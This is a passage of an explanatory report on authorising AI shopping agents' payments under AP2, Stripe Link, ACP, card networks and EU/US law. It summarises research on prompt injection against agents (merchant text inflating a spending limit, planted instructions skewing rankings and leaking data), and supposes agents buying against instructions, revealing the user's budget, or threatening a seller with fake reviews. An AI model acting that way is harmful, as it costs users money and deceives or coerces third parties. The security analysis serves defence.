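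| The agent picked blue shoes instead of red, and the user approved them | The Cart Mandate, which shows the blue shoes and the user's signature | Whether the screen made the mistake easy to see |
| The agent bought something outside the user's limits | The difference between the Intent Mandate and the cart | Whether a vague instruction allowed the purchase |
| The merchant took the money and never shipped | The mandate and proof of payment, with no proof of shipping | Whether goods that did arrive matched their description |
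| A fraudster took over the account and used its agent | Records of how the person logged in and signed | Who signed, if the fraudster passed every check |
| Someone altered the order on its way, such as the delivery address | A signature that no longer matches | Little, if somebody checks the signature |

Google called this a guide and left each payment network to write its own liability rules. It wanted a user, merchant or card issuer to be responsible in most cases, and an AI agent only if a crucial decision by the agent turned out to be wrong.

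The evidence about the blue shoes helps the merchant and hurts the user. If Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had signed a Cart Mandate for each forbidden request they approved, the record would have looked like clear consent.

Version 0.2 offers the user more help when an agent exceeds its limits. If the sneakers had cost $210, the credential provider should have refused to release a token. If it released one anyway, the documents would show a signed limit of $200 and a payment of $210, and the user could identify the company that failed to check.

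Purchases that meet every limit and still disappoint the user are harder to dispute. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for judging whether an agent has done what its user asked, gives the example of a replacement laptop charger. Under Verifiable Intent, a similar system from Mastercard, the user signs limits that allow certain merchants and a price of up to $60 but leave out the need for a 100-watt unit for a particular laptop. The agent buys a charger that doesn't meet this requirement. The identity, limits and payment are in order, and the merchant has delivered what the agent ordered, so the card network finds no grounds to reverse the payment.

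AP2's line-items limit could have prevented this if the user had signed for the right charger's product code. But the agent proposes the codes, and a user who can't tell one code from another would have to trust the agent.

### Criticisms and replies

In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it. The retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service each have accurate records, but nothing links the charge to the instruction. Luitel accepts that AP2's records can show the limits a user approved, but objects that AP2 doesn't settle who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the evidence or how anyone can retrieve it later.

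AP2's designers deliberately left open who bears a loss, since card networks and other payment systems already have rules for disputes. The gaps in record-keeping are harder to defend. The shopping agent and the merchant may each have a copy of the Checkout Mandate, while the card network normally has only the Payment Mandate. If the merchant has deleted its copy by the time a dispute starts, the user depends on the company whose agent made the mistake to provide one. Google says automatic retrieval would be very useful but has left it out of the current version.

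AP2 would stop the shirt purchase at a shop that requires a mandate, because the user never signed one. It would not stop the purchase at a shop that accepts a card saved in the user's account, which is how Operator bought Geoffrey Fowler's eggs. Even carefully signed limits don't protect a user whose agent can also use an ordinary checkout.

Security researchers have concentrated on what happens before the user signs. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 of the protocol and rated eight of them high-risk in at least one type of deployment. They conclude that a valid signature doesn't guarantee that a purchase reflects what the user wanted if someone has manipulated the information the agent used to write the mandate. In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera for at most $50 but approves a limit of $80, because the merchant's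 text led the agent to conclude that the purchase might need a higher limit.

The cap kept the merchant from taking more than $80, but the merchant itself had raised it to that amount. Aviv and colleagues recommend that ordinary code, not a model, compare the proposed limits with the user's request. They also want the trusted surface to display the exact maximum and warn the user when a mandate doesn't restrict who gets paid.

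They also list cases in which the screen shows one thing and the user signs another. In a sample request in Google's documentation, for a $150 pet rabbit, the agent sends the trusted surface the text to display and, separately, the mandates to sign. The two match in the sample. If they didn't, and the trusted surface failed to compare them, the user could be shown a $150 rabbit and sign for something else.

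Aviv and colleagues also summarise earlier work on version 0.1. Debi and colleagues found that planted instructions could change an agent's product rankings and make it leak user data despite the signed mandates, and Lan and colleagues found ways to reuse mandates. Version 0.2 added defences against reuse. Spending limits can't prevent data leaks, because an agent can give away an address without paying anyone.

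For payments in stablecoins, digital currencies tied to the value of an ordinary one, the user's wallet signs an authorisation separate from the mandate, and a third party submits it to the blockchain. *Signed but Unbound* (2026) points out that the blockchain software checks only the fields the wallet signed. A limit that appears only in the mandate is therefore not enforced at that stage. The paper proposes a receiving program that accepts only payments that match the mandate, which would not require changes to existing stablecoins.

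### The FIDO Alliance and adoption by late 2026

In April 2026 Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, which replace passwords with a key stored on the user's device. Google said in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the move would keep AP2 independent of any one platform and speed up its adoption. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which Google helped to develop and which works with AP2, went to FIDO at the same time.

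According to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*, FIDO set up one working group on how users delegate actions to agents and another on payments that agents start. The payments group is starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. National Technology News' *Google backs development of open standards for agentic payments* reports that FIDO's plans cover proof of the user's instructions, proof that an agent is acting for a real user, and ways to keep purchases within approved limits. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, warned that without shared rules the industry risked fragmentation, inconsistent security and unclear accountability, and he presented AP2 and Verifiable Intent as a response to that risk.

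Companies have been quicker to support AP2 than to use it. More than 60 organisations, including American Express, Mastercard and Coinbase, took part at its launch, according to TestingCatalog's *Google unveils AP2 open protocol for agent payments*. Almost a year later, Aviv and colleagues could find no complete public deployment, so they had to build their own test system. Google's sample programs use simulated payment companies, so developers can try them without moving real money.

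One obstacle is that many merchants' sites don't support agents or don't let them in. AP2 works alongside the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard that lets agents search a shop's catalogue and fill a cart. Only 26 sites had adopted that standard by September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining UCP*). In *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026), software that openly identified itself as automated visited 555 merchants' sites and could not read even the home page at 105 of them (19%). The share was 29% for retailers and 43% for the 35 travel sites.

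The same researchers note that mandates are strong evidence of the facts people sign, but exist only where a merchant has adopted them. Their study also suggests why adoption would help users. Of 330 merchants with online stores, only 18 published enough information for an agent to work out the full price in advance. Without that information, an agent with a $200 limit can't tell whether a $190 item will fit once tax and delivery are added. A merchant that uses AP2 has to sign a checkout before the agent pays, and in the sneaker example that checkout includes the total.

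On 17 November 2026 Google made the task mode of its Gemini assistant free in six countries. US users can have it pay by card through tokens from Visa and Mastercard, according to *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026). Newsroom America reported that the mode has spending caps and tagged the report "AP2". The tag doesn't establish that shops are checking signed mandates, because Google could enforce a cap inside its own product. The shop would then have no signed proof of what the user had allowed.

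## Approval in card, wallet and bank payments

AP2 protects a purchase only if the shop or the payment companies check signed mandates, and hardly any do so yet. Other companies have designed their systems to work with shops' existing card checkouts. Once the user approves a purchase, these systems give the agent a temporary substitute instead of the user's card number, so the shop sees an ordinary card payment.

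### Stripe's wallet for agents

Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, opened its consumer wallet, Link, to agents in April 2026. Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* described the central rule at launch, which was that a person reviews each request before the agent receives anything it can pay with. Stripe's developer guide, *Enable agents to spend*, sets out the steps. Suppose an online shop is selling the $300 bicycle.

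1. The agent sends Link a "spend request" with the amount, the seller and a description of at least 100 characters. It can also list the items, tax and shipping.
2. Link shows the request to the user, who has 30 minutes to approve it with a fingerprint, face scan or other passkey.
3. Link gives the agent a one-time card number or a payment token. Stripe can restrict it to an amount, a currency and a merchant.
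4. The agent enters the card number at the checkout, as a person would.

If shipping raises the total to $340, the agent has to ask for approval again. The user doesn't have to be present when the agent pays. In Stripe's sample, the card expires 12 hours after the agent creates the request.

As with Operator's prompts, the agent writes the description the user reads, so if it misread the frame size, the description would probably repeat the error. CHEQ, the internet draft by Rosenberg and colleagues, avoids this by having the seller sign the description. Link checks the amount but not the goods, and according to its help page, users approve only the proposed spending. They remain responsible even if the agent buys a different product from the one it showed them. The fingerprint is therefore good evidence that the user agreed to spend $300, but much weaker evidence that they agreed to buy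 this bicycle.

Hill said Stripe planned to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent could act without asking. Link's product page, *Give your agent a wallet you control*, describes a choice between approving each purchase and approving a budget. According to Link's help page, however, every purchase still required a biometric check in late November 2026.

### The Agentic Commerce Protocol and ChatGPT Wallet

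The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) is an open standard for shops that connect directly to an agent. According to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, Stripe, OpenAI and Meta built it. Once the user approves a purchase, the shopping app sends the payment details to the shop's own payment provider with an "allowance". The sample allowance in ACP's *Delegate payment* permits one payment of up to $100 to one merchant, for one checkout session, before a stated expiry time. The provider returns a token, which the shop charges.

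Tying the token to a checkout session limits it more tightly than an amount and a merchant alone would, because a thief could not use it for a different cart at the same shop. But the allowance doesn't list the goods, so proving what was in the cart requires the merchant's record of the session. Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec* leaves refunds and chargebacks (card payments reversed after a dispute) with the merchant and its payment provider, as in any other online sale.

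OpenAI first used the protocol for Instant Checkout, which let people buy inside ChatGPT. Ortutay and Sweet (2026) report in *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop* that Instant Checkout was prone to errors and that its 4% fee put merchants off. OpenAI retired it in March 2026.

Its successor, ChatGPT Wallet, came out on 13 November for dots, OpenAI's always-on agents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then confirms with a check such as Face ID. The card network issues a token with its own number, security code and expiry date only after this confirmation. Each approval leaves a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy, not only the amount.

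OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes the product as the first wallet to combine hidden card details and a check on every purchase with the card's existing rewards and dispute protections. Stripe's wallet already had the first two features, but under Stripe's terms some Link purchases go through a separate card and earn the user no rewards on their own. OpenAI has limited the launch to US subscribers on its Pro plan. It expects users to eventually hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Constantin reports that Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform and that United Airlines plans to block them from booking tickets.

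### Visa and Mastercard

Card networks carry payments between the shop's bank and the user's bank, so they can enforce a limit whichever agent or shop is involved. Visa describes its Visa Intelligent Commerce programme as doing this with two comparisons. The user first confirms an instruction with a passkey. When the agent requests a payment credential for a specific amount and shop, Visa compares the request with the instruction. When the shop tries to take the money, Visa compares the charge with the agent's request, so a $340 charge on a $300 credential should fail.

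Visa also requires agents to register, so that it can check their digital signatures before releasing a credential. Users can set spending limits, restrict the kinds of merchant and require their own approval for purchases above a chosen amount, according to Visa (2026).

These limits suit the information in an ordinary card payment, which includes the amount, the merchant and the merchant's line of business but not the items bought. Visa therefore also collects information from the agent about each purchase, for use in disputes.

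Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, gave Ortutay and Sweet the example of a user who asks for wireless headphones under $150 and leaves the agent to choose and buy a pair. Visa expects that most purchases will at first include a notification that the user must approve. Forestell suggested that after a thousand of these purchases the agent might ask, "Do you want me to just not check?" That would be a poor time to ask, because a user tired of approval requests may have approved bad purchases too.

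Visa (2026) tested 22 models from 12 developers on 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a television for someone who hadn't settled on the specifications. A model had to find out the person's needs in conversation and buy nothing if no product fitted. The models failed 42.8% of the runs. The best model passed 82.2% of its runs and the worst 28.9%. Some failures may not have been wrong purchases, because a model could also fail by choosing without asking enough questions. Still, a network that checks only the price and the shop would catch few of these errors.

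Few people yet rely on such checks. In September 2026, PYMNTS reported that Visa's chief executive said AI shopping had arrived but agentic payments had not (*Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven't*, 2026). By late October, nearly 50 AI companies were using Visa's system in live products, and Visa expected that number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). But *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that agents were still making few purchases.

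Mastercard's Agent Pay also gives agents tokens in place of card numbers. Ortutay and Sweet describe a business version in which a coffee shop authorises an agent to buy services from web and advertising companies for a launch campaign. The campaign may involve many small purchases from sellers the owner has never heard of, so having to approve each one would remove the benefit of using an agent. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which records limits that the user signs in advance, suits this kind of buying better.

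### Stablecoins

Users of the Agentic Wallet from Cobo, a company that stores digital assets, approve an agent's permissions in advance. Under the wallet's terms, the agent can make transactions only within these permissions, called a "Pact". In one version of the wallet, every transaction needs two parts of a cryptographic key, one on the agent's machine and one held by Cobo. A hijacked agent therefore can't move money alone, and Cobo can withhold its part if a transfer breaks the Pact.

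The limit matters more than it would on a card, because nobody can normally reverse a blockchain transfer and there is no card issuer to ask for a chargeback. Companies' terms can also put the risk on the user. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, makes users solely responsible for their agents in its *Agent Platform Terms of Use*, including for actions they gave no specific instruction for and for agents that their own agent has created.

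| System | Who asks the user | When | Limit | Proof that remains | Purchases with the user absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link agent wallet | Link, on the agent's request | Before Link releases a card or token | Amount, currency, merchant, one use | The spend request and a log in the Link app | Payment can follow approval by hours; the help page rules out unapproved purchases |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The shopping app | Before checkout is completed | Maximum amount, merchant, checkout session, expiry | The allowance and the merchant's checkout record | The sample allowance covers one approved purchase |
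| ChatGPT Wallet | ChatGPT | Before the network issues a token | The items, total and card shown | A record of each approval | Planned |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | The agent, with a passkey check | When the user gives or confirms an instruction | Amount, merchant, type of merchant, approval threshold | The instruction and data about the purchase | Yes, within the user's limits |
| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | The app where the user signs | Before the agent shops | Signed limits, such as merchants and price | The signed limits | Yes |
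| Cobo | The wallet | Before the agent starts | The Pact | The Pact and the blockchain record | Yes |

### Exact amounts and payees in EU law

European Union law already governs how people must approve many of these payments. The second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires strong customer authentication when a payer starts an electronic payment. The payer must prove their identity with at least two of the following: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint.

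For online payments, the directive also requires dynamic linking. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and the authentication produces a code that is valid only for that amount and payee. Legislators wanted to stop criminals from altering a payment after the customer approved it, and the same mechanism stops an agent from doing so.

This rule works well when an agent prepares a purchase and then asks the user to approve it. The user sees "€300 to this bicycle shop" and authenticates, and the payment goes through. The rule is a poor fit for a standing authorisation to buy a road bicycle from any shop for at most €400. The payee and final amount are not known when the user signs, so even a secure signature cannot be linked to an exact payment.

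Several partial workarounds exist. If the user has already chosen the shop, the bank can authenticate an exact sum to be blocked on the card, and the shop can later charge that sum or less. This resembles Link's one-time card, but it doesn't let the agent compare shops.

Payments that the shop starts, such as a monthly subscription charge or a grocer's charge for weekly orders, fall outside the requirement, although a user who agrees to them online has to authenticate at the outset. A user who gave consent without an exact amount can ask for a refund within eight weeks if the shop charges more than they could reasonably have expected. The exclusion is harder to apply when an agent chooses a bicycle and presses the payment button, since the payer's side has then started the payment.

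The rules also exempt some payments, at the bank's discretion:

- Payments of up to €30, until the total since the last authentication passes €100 or the payer has made five in a row. The bank chooses which of the two to count.
- Payments to a payee on a list of trusted payees that the user has set up with their bank.
- A series of payments of the same amount to the same payee, after the first.
- Payments that the payment provider judges low-risk. The ceiling depends on the provider's fraud rate. For online card payments it is €100 if fraud is at most 0.13% by value, and €500 if it is at most 0.01%.

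An agent could therefore buy a few €20 inner tubes without interrupting the user, but it could buy a €300 bicycle that way only from a trusted shop or through a provider with little fraud. The bank may still require authentication, and the agent would then have to contact the user. If a payment turns out to be unauthorised and the payer's provider did not require strong authentication, the payer bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently.

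### Unauthorised payments in the United States

US federal law has no general requirement like dynamic linking. It focuses on who bears the loss when a payment goes wrong, which depends on whether the payment was "unauthorised". Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers debit cards, bank accounts and prepaid accounts. It defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it.

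Regulation E has an exception that is important for agents. If a consumer gives someone the means of access to an account, such as a card or code, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The official commentary applies this to a family member or co-worker who exceeds their authority. If someone lends a brother a debit card to buy a $100 helmet and he spends $500, the cardholder is liable for the full $500.

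It is unclear who starts the transfer when an agent pays, because the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. On one reading, the agent is the user's tool, so the user made the payment and it can't be unauthorised. On another, the company that runs the agent is the person to whom the user gave access, so the payment falls within the exception. On both readings, the user bears the cost of the agent's own mistakes.

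Prompt injection is a harder case. If an attacker's hidden text makes the agent send $100 to a stranger, the user can argue that the attacker started the transfer without authority and gave the user nothing in return. The bank can reply that the agent made the payment and the user had given it access to the account. The commentary favours consumers whom a thief tricks into handing over a card or code, but here the attacker tricked the agent. The user's argument seems stronger, since the user never gave the attacker access. The Act puts the burden of proving authorisation on the bank, so wallet companies' approval records are useful to banks as well as merchants.

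Since October 2026, Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026) has treated connecting an agent to Link as authorising its purchases, including those that are unintended, result from bugs or hallucinations, or depart from the user's instructions. Under its protection scheme for US consumers, Stripe does not treat an agent's purchases as unauthorised unless Stripe's own technical failures caused them.

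These terms largely match Regulation E for ordinary mistakes, but they go further than the law clearly supports when an agent is hijacked. The Act doesn't allow a contract to waive the rights it gives consumers, though the terms may still discourage users from making claims.

Users who want to stop an agent should disconnect it in the Link app and also tell their bank. Disconnecting it cancels its unused cards but may not stop recurring payments the user has already approved. Under Regulation E, the exception ends only when the consumer notifies the financial institution.

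Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, caps the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. Use by anyone with actual, implied or apparent authority does not count as unauthorised, so the cap will usually not cover purchases by an agent the user has connected. Regulation Z still gives cardholders a right to dispute charges for goods that the seller did not deliver as agreed.

Stablecoin payments may have neither kind of protection. In January 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to read Regulation E as covering some digital-currency accounts, but it withdrew the proposal that May.

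Regulators have done little to fill these gaps. The Trump administration has signalled that it wants agents to flourish, and quick changes to US payment law look unlikely. The CMA's rule on illegal conduct by agents doesn't help UK users whose agent buys the wrong product, because that is not in itself illegal.

### The wrong helmet for $100

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a bicycle helmet in size large for at most $100. The agent orders a small one for $100, and the shop sends it. The spending limit worked, and the shop supplied what the agent ordered.

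In the United States, a user who paid by debit card has little chance of recovering the money from the bank under Regulation E, because the user gave the agent access and arguably benefited by receiving the helmet. Paying by credit card would not help much either, because the shop delivered the goods as agreed. The user's best hope is the shop's returns policy. If the shop takes the helmet back, the user loses only the $12 postage. If the sale was final, the loss is probably the full $100.

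*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, argues that because no one can list every condition in advance, a user can always claim that some unapproved detail made the purchase unauthorised. In its example, a flight connection meets every stated requirement but leaves one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The user could say that a usable ticket was an implicit condition.

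The condition for buying the helmet was explicit, which strengthens the complaint against the agent's provider. It helps less against the bank, because Regulation E leaves consumers liable even when someone they gave access to disobeys a clear instruction. Someone who had used Link to approve a $100 payment to the shop would find it even harder to deny authorising it.

According to Link's help page, Link handles charges above the approved amount, the merchant handles wrong or damaged deliveries, and the agent's platform handles cases where the agent chose the wrong product. For this helmet, the user would go to the platform. Stripe may consider a refund case by case but does not promise one. If Link used a separate card for the purchase, the user's statement shows a charge from Link, which may complicate a dispute with their bank.

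If a user in the EU authenticated a €100 payment to a shop, the payment was authorised and the bank doesn't have to refund it. But EU consumer law lets people withdraw from most online purchases from a business within 14 days of delivery, without giving a reason. The shop must refund the price and standard delivery, and the user usually pays the return postage, so a mistaken purchase costs a few euros. This right doesn't cover purchases from private sellers, such as someone selling a used bicycle, or tickets for a concert or flight on a fixed date.

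The outcome is less certain if the agent bought the helmet while the user was away, under an exemption from strong authentication, because PSD2 doesn't make clear whether consent given to an agent covers a purchase that breaks the user's instructions. The bank would point to the instruction to spend up to €100. The user would reply that they had consented only to a large helmet and had never seen this payment. If the user won, they would owe nothing, since the bank had not required strong authentication.

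Small changes to the facts move the loss elsewhere.

| What happened | United States, debit card | EU, online card payment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ordered a large helmet and the shop sent a small one | The shop is at fault, and the user can usually dispute the charge under card network rules | The shop must put it right or refund the user |
| The user gave the agent the card itself, and it spent $130 (€130) | The user bears the full amount unless they had already told the bank to stop the agent | Authentication for €100 does not cover €130, so the user has a strong claim to a refund |
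| A hijacked agent paid a stranger without asking | Disputed: the bank may argue that the user gave the agent access | The bank must normally refund the payment unless the user was fraudulent or grossly negligent |

Forestell told Ortutay and Sweet that in a dispute Visa will ask, as usual, whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. Those questions don't settle the helmet case, because the user did want a helmet for $100 and the shop did nothing wrong. Visa's answer is to collect better data, which would show that the agent changed "large" to "small".

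That record would help only if someone then had to pay for the mistake. The agent's provider is best able to prevent it, by improving the model or checking the size before ordering, but payment law in both places deals mainly with the user, the bank and the shop. Unless the provider's terms promise compensation, the user would have to bring an ordinary contract or consumer claim, which few people would do over $100.

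## Which bargaining moves the existing rules cover

Payment law and spending limits take effect when somebody tries to move money, which is the eighth of nine stages in the bicycle deal. By then the agent has made offers, may have told the seller the user's budget, and has agreed on a price. A user who wants a say in those steps depends on rules that companies wrote mainly for purchases.

The table below applies three kinds of rule to eight bargaining moves. The answers on confirmation prompts follow OpenAI's mid-2026 guide for developers. Where Operator's system prompt differs from the guide, they cover both, using the parts of the prompt that Willison reproduced. Spending limits are caps that a wallet or card network, such as Link or Visa, enforces. The answers on signed mandates follow version 0.2 of AP2. A promise is a statement that the user will do something if the deal goes ahead,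 such as collecting the bicycle on Saturday.

| Move | Does a confirmation prompt cover it? | Does a spending limit? | Does a signed mandate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First offer, $250 | Yes, as a message "representing the user to a third party" | No | No, because no checkout exists yet |
| Counteroffer, $280 | Yes under the 2026 guide; unclear for Operator, which was not to ask before "other intermediate steps" | No | No |
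| Disclosing the $400 budget | Yes, as a message and perhaps as "financial information" | No | No |
| Promise | Yes, as a message | No | Only if it leads to a payment |
| Ultimatum | Yes, as a message | No | No |
| Threat | Yes, as a message, if the model doesn't refuse to write it | No | No |
| Acceptance | Yes, as a message or a submitted form | No | At a shop's checkout, yes: the merchant needs a mandate "before completing the Checkout". In a chat, no |
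| Payment | Yes, under "Confirming financial transactions" | Only if the payment breaks the limit | Yes, on the spot or in advance, and the amount "MUST be within the range" |

Only approval prompts cover the first six moves, because each move is a message. Under OpenAI's guide, the question "Is the bicycle still for sale?" needs the same approval as "Take $300 or I'll report the listing as stolen." OpenAI tells developers that a request for approval should explain the risk, so a good prompt would point out the threat, but the model that wrote the threat also writes the explanation.

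A Codex user can easily lose this protection by choosing "Always allow" for a mail program. That permission covers the whole app, so the user may see no prompt for any of the first seven moves.

An agent's promises can create obligations that a payment limit doesn't prevent. Suppose the agent gets the bicycle for $300 by promising that the user will also buy the seller's spare wheels for $200 next month. The user has now agreed to spend $500, although the limit is $400. A mandate that allows one payment of up to $400 lets the first payment through and blocks the second, which leaves the user in breach of the promise.

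### Counteroffers and the rule on messages

Operator's instructions conflict on whether a counteroffer needs the user's approval, because a counteroffer is both a message and an intermediate step. OpenAI has not said which category takes precedence.

The case for asking the user before sending a counteroffer looks stronger than the case against. OpenAI listed messages among the actions to confirm, while "intermediate steps" is a catch-all whose only example was adding items to a cart. A user can later empty a cart without affecting anyone else, but a seller who reads a counteroffer can accept it.

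The argument against asking is that the rest of the sentence required approval before the "final step" of a task. If the task is to buy a bicycle, the final step is the payment, and every message before it is preparation. On this reading, the rule on messages applies to tasks that consist of sending one, such as "email my landlord about the boiler". Operator would then be much more usable as a negotiator, since the user wouldn't face a prompt in every round, but it could also offer $390 without telling the user.

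OpenAI's later wording favours asking the user first. In July 2025 OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT agent to seek confirmation before finalising actions that "affect the state of the world", such as buying something or sending an email. An offer that the seller can accept fits this description better than a question about tyre size. OpenAI's mid-2026 guide leaves out the exception for intermediate steps and lists messages among the actions that always need approval immediately beforehand.

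The user also cannot approve the whole negotiation at once. OpenAI lets one approval request cover several "imminent, well-defined" actions but not "unclear future steps". A plan to offer $250, then $280, then $300 specifies each amount, but whether the second offer makes sense depends on the seller's reply to the first. If the seller answers $250 with $270, an offer of $280 would be more than the seller asked for.

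The shorter list in OpenAI's main guide as of late November 2026 doesn't mention messages. Under that list alone, an ordinary counteroffer might not need approval, because the agent can usually withdraw it until the seller accepts. Revealing the user's budget would need approval, because it transmits data and the disclosure can't be undone.

OpenAI's test scores don't help much in predicting what an agent would do in a negotiation. ChatGPT agent asked for approval before 99.9% of "high-stakes communications", but OpenAI did not define the term. A $280 counteroffer may be too minor to count as high-stakes, in which case the overall score of 91.0% is the better guide.

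### No rule that names negotiation or threats

No 2026 rule from a developer, payment company or regulator appears to require a person's approval specifically for negotiation or threats. Neither is in OpenAI's mid-2026 lists, and AP2 has no limits on offers or messages. The closest rule is OpenAI's, which refers to representing the user to a third party. IMDA's advice on irreversible actions is also close because it covers communications in general.

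AI companies' general usage policies forbid people from using their models to threaten others. These bans may stop the worst messages, but they give the user no control over lawful ones, such as a final offer, a bluff or a remark about their budget.

Some companies may have rules they haven't published. Since GPT-5.4, developers have been able to write their own confirmation policies, and they don't have to publish them. A shopping company, for example, may already require approval for final offers.

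The organisations writing standards for agents have concentrated on whether a purchase was authorised. Kaushik lists the information that fraud systems, dispute processes and regulators need: what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. An agent that reached a $300 price by threatening the seller could pass all these tests if nobody had told it not to make threats.

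The remit of FIDO's two working groups doesn't include bargaining either. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) describes their job as defining how agents authenticate users, verify intent and carry out transactions. The delegation group, led by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, could still take up bargaining, since the FIDO Alliance says the group's work includes the boundary between what the user starts and what the agent starts.

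### What AP2 records of a negotiation

The roadmap for the 2025 version of Google's AP2 listed support for "real-time negotiations between buyer and seller agents" as a long-term aim. Google also described the exchange of mandates as a "formal, auditable negotiation" that ends in a binding digital contract. But the parties signed only the user's intent, the cart and the payment, so any offers they made along the way were unsigned.

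In version 0.2 of its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), Google lists price negotiation among the jobs that agents will take over, and says that a Checkout Mandate refers to purchase details "negotiated between the agent and the merchant", but defines no message for negotiating them. The specification puts catalogues, changes to a checkout and how the parties communicate outside its scope, leaving them to a commerce protocol such as the Universal Commerce Protocol. Google recommends extending that protocol to support new kinds of shopping. If agents get a standard way to negotiate prices, it will probably come from a commerce protocol, and AP2 will continue to check the result.

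This division makes sense for security. AP2's designers treat the shopping agent as a possible attacker, and an agent can't argue its way past a check that ignores what it says.

The same design hides threats. Suppose two agents each want the same model of bicycle, advertised at $420, from the same online shop. One asks politely for a discount and gets the price down to $300. The other threatens to post fifty one-star reviews unless the shop charges $300, and the shop gives in.

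Each agent's closed Payment Mandate contains the payee, the amount, the payment method and a hash of the checkout. Each checkout lists the bicycle, the total, the delivery terms and the returns policy. The two sets of documents differ only in order numbers, times and codes, so the merchant, the credential provider and the processor reach the same result for both purchases, and both go through. AP2 has an optional field for signs of risk, but the trusted surface fills it in when it creates the mandate, and AP2 does not give the trusted surface the earlier messages.

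A seller's agent could also threaten the user's agent, and the documents would show only that the user's agent had accepted a price within the limit.

In a dispute, the records could count against the threatened shop. Courts can set aside an agreement made under an improper threat, but the shop would have to prove the threat from its own message logs. The other side could point to a $300 checkout that the shop signed.

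### Whether a new limit could catch a threat

Developers can add limits to AP2. Each one needs a unique name, a definition of the data it contains, including which parts the agent may hide from a verifier, and a procedure for checking it. A developer who wanted to forbid threats, for example, would have to specify how to check for them.

Limits on what an agent says while bargaining are hard to check, because software checks every limit against the closed mandate, which contains no messages. Google leaves the contents of the checkout open, so a shop could add a transcript of the negotiation, or a hash of one. A hash would show only that nobody had swapped the transcript, so whoever checks the limit would still need the text. The user's wallet company might therefore end up reading every message the agent sent to the seller.

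A rule against threats needs a way to decide whether a message is a threat. AP2 requires ordinary code to run the checks, and code can search for "or else" but can't reliably recognise "It would be a shame if your other customers heard about this frame." A separate language model could read the transcript and sign a statement that it found no threat, so that the code only had to check the signature. But the result would depend on a model's judgement, which AP2's designers wanted to keep out of the checks.

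Even a perfect check at checkout would do little for a seller who receives a threat. If the seller refuses to give in, the deal never reaches checkout and no check takes place. If the seller gives in, the check happens after the seller has read the threat. It could still block the purchase and so remove the agent's reward for threatening, which might be useful if agents learn from such outcomes.

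Limits on price are easier to write. A user might demand at least 15% off the advertised price, which on a $420 bicycle means paying at most $357. Code can calculate that, but only if it has both the discount and the advertised price. If the user puts the limit in the Checkout Mandate, the merchant learns the smallest discount the user will accept and has little reason to offer a bigger one. If the limit goes in the Payment Mandate, the credential provider has to check it, but it doesn't normally see the prices in the checkout.

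A different approach would use AP2's method without its payments. The method requires an agent to show a signed mandate before it acts. Google says the method could later apply to other actions, and developers can define new types of mandate. A marketplace could refuse to deliver an acceptance to the seller until the agent showed a mandate allowing it to accept. This would work best where the site has an "Accept offer" button, because the marketplace then knows exactly what the agent is doing. Sites have no button for threats, so the marketplace would again need something that can judge what a message means.

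### Who learns the $400 ceiling

Anyone who can read a spending limit learns how much the user is prepared to pay. The table shows how much the bicycle's seller, who would accept $280, gains from knowing this.

| Price | How it might come about | User's gain | Seller's gain | Check against a $400 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $280 | The seller gives way completely | $120 | $0 | Pass |
| $340 | The two sides split the difference evenly | $60 | $60 | Pass |
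| $400 | The seller learns the ceiling and holds out for it | $0 | $120 | Pass |
| $401 | The agent overspends | −$1 | $121 | Fail |

An even split is only a convenient benchmark, since the real price depends on how patient each side is and what other buyers and bicycles are available. Compared with an even split, the disclosure costs the user $60. The limit check can't detect this loss because it passes both $340 and $400.

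In the 2025 version of AP2, merchants routinely learned the user's spending limit. The user signed an Intent Mandate that included the agent's plain-language account of the request, and the agent sent it to the merchant. In Google's Las Vegas concert example, that account included the $1,000 budget. The timing made this worse for the user, because in Google's diagram of a purchase the merchant's agent receives the Intent Mandate before it draws up the cart and its price.

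Google presented a similar disclosure as an advantage. It imagined a user who wants a jacket in a green that the shop has run out of and is willing to pay up to 20% more for it. The merchant's agent reads this in the signed mandate, looks for a returned jacket or places a special order, and comes back with a higher price. The user can then buy a jacket that would otherwise have been unavailable, or decline. But if the jacket normally sells for $100, the merchant now knows that it can ask $120, even if the special order costs it only $5 more.

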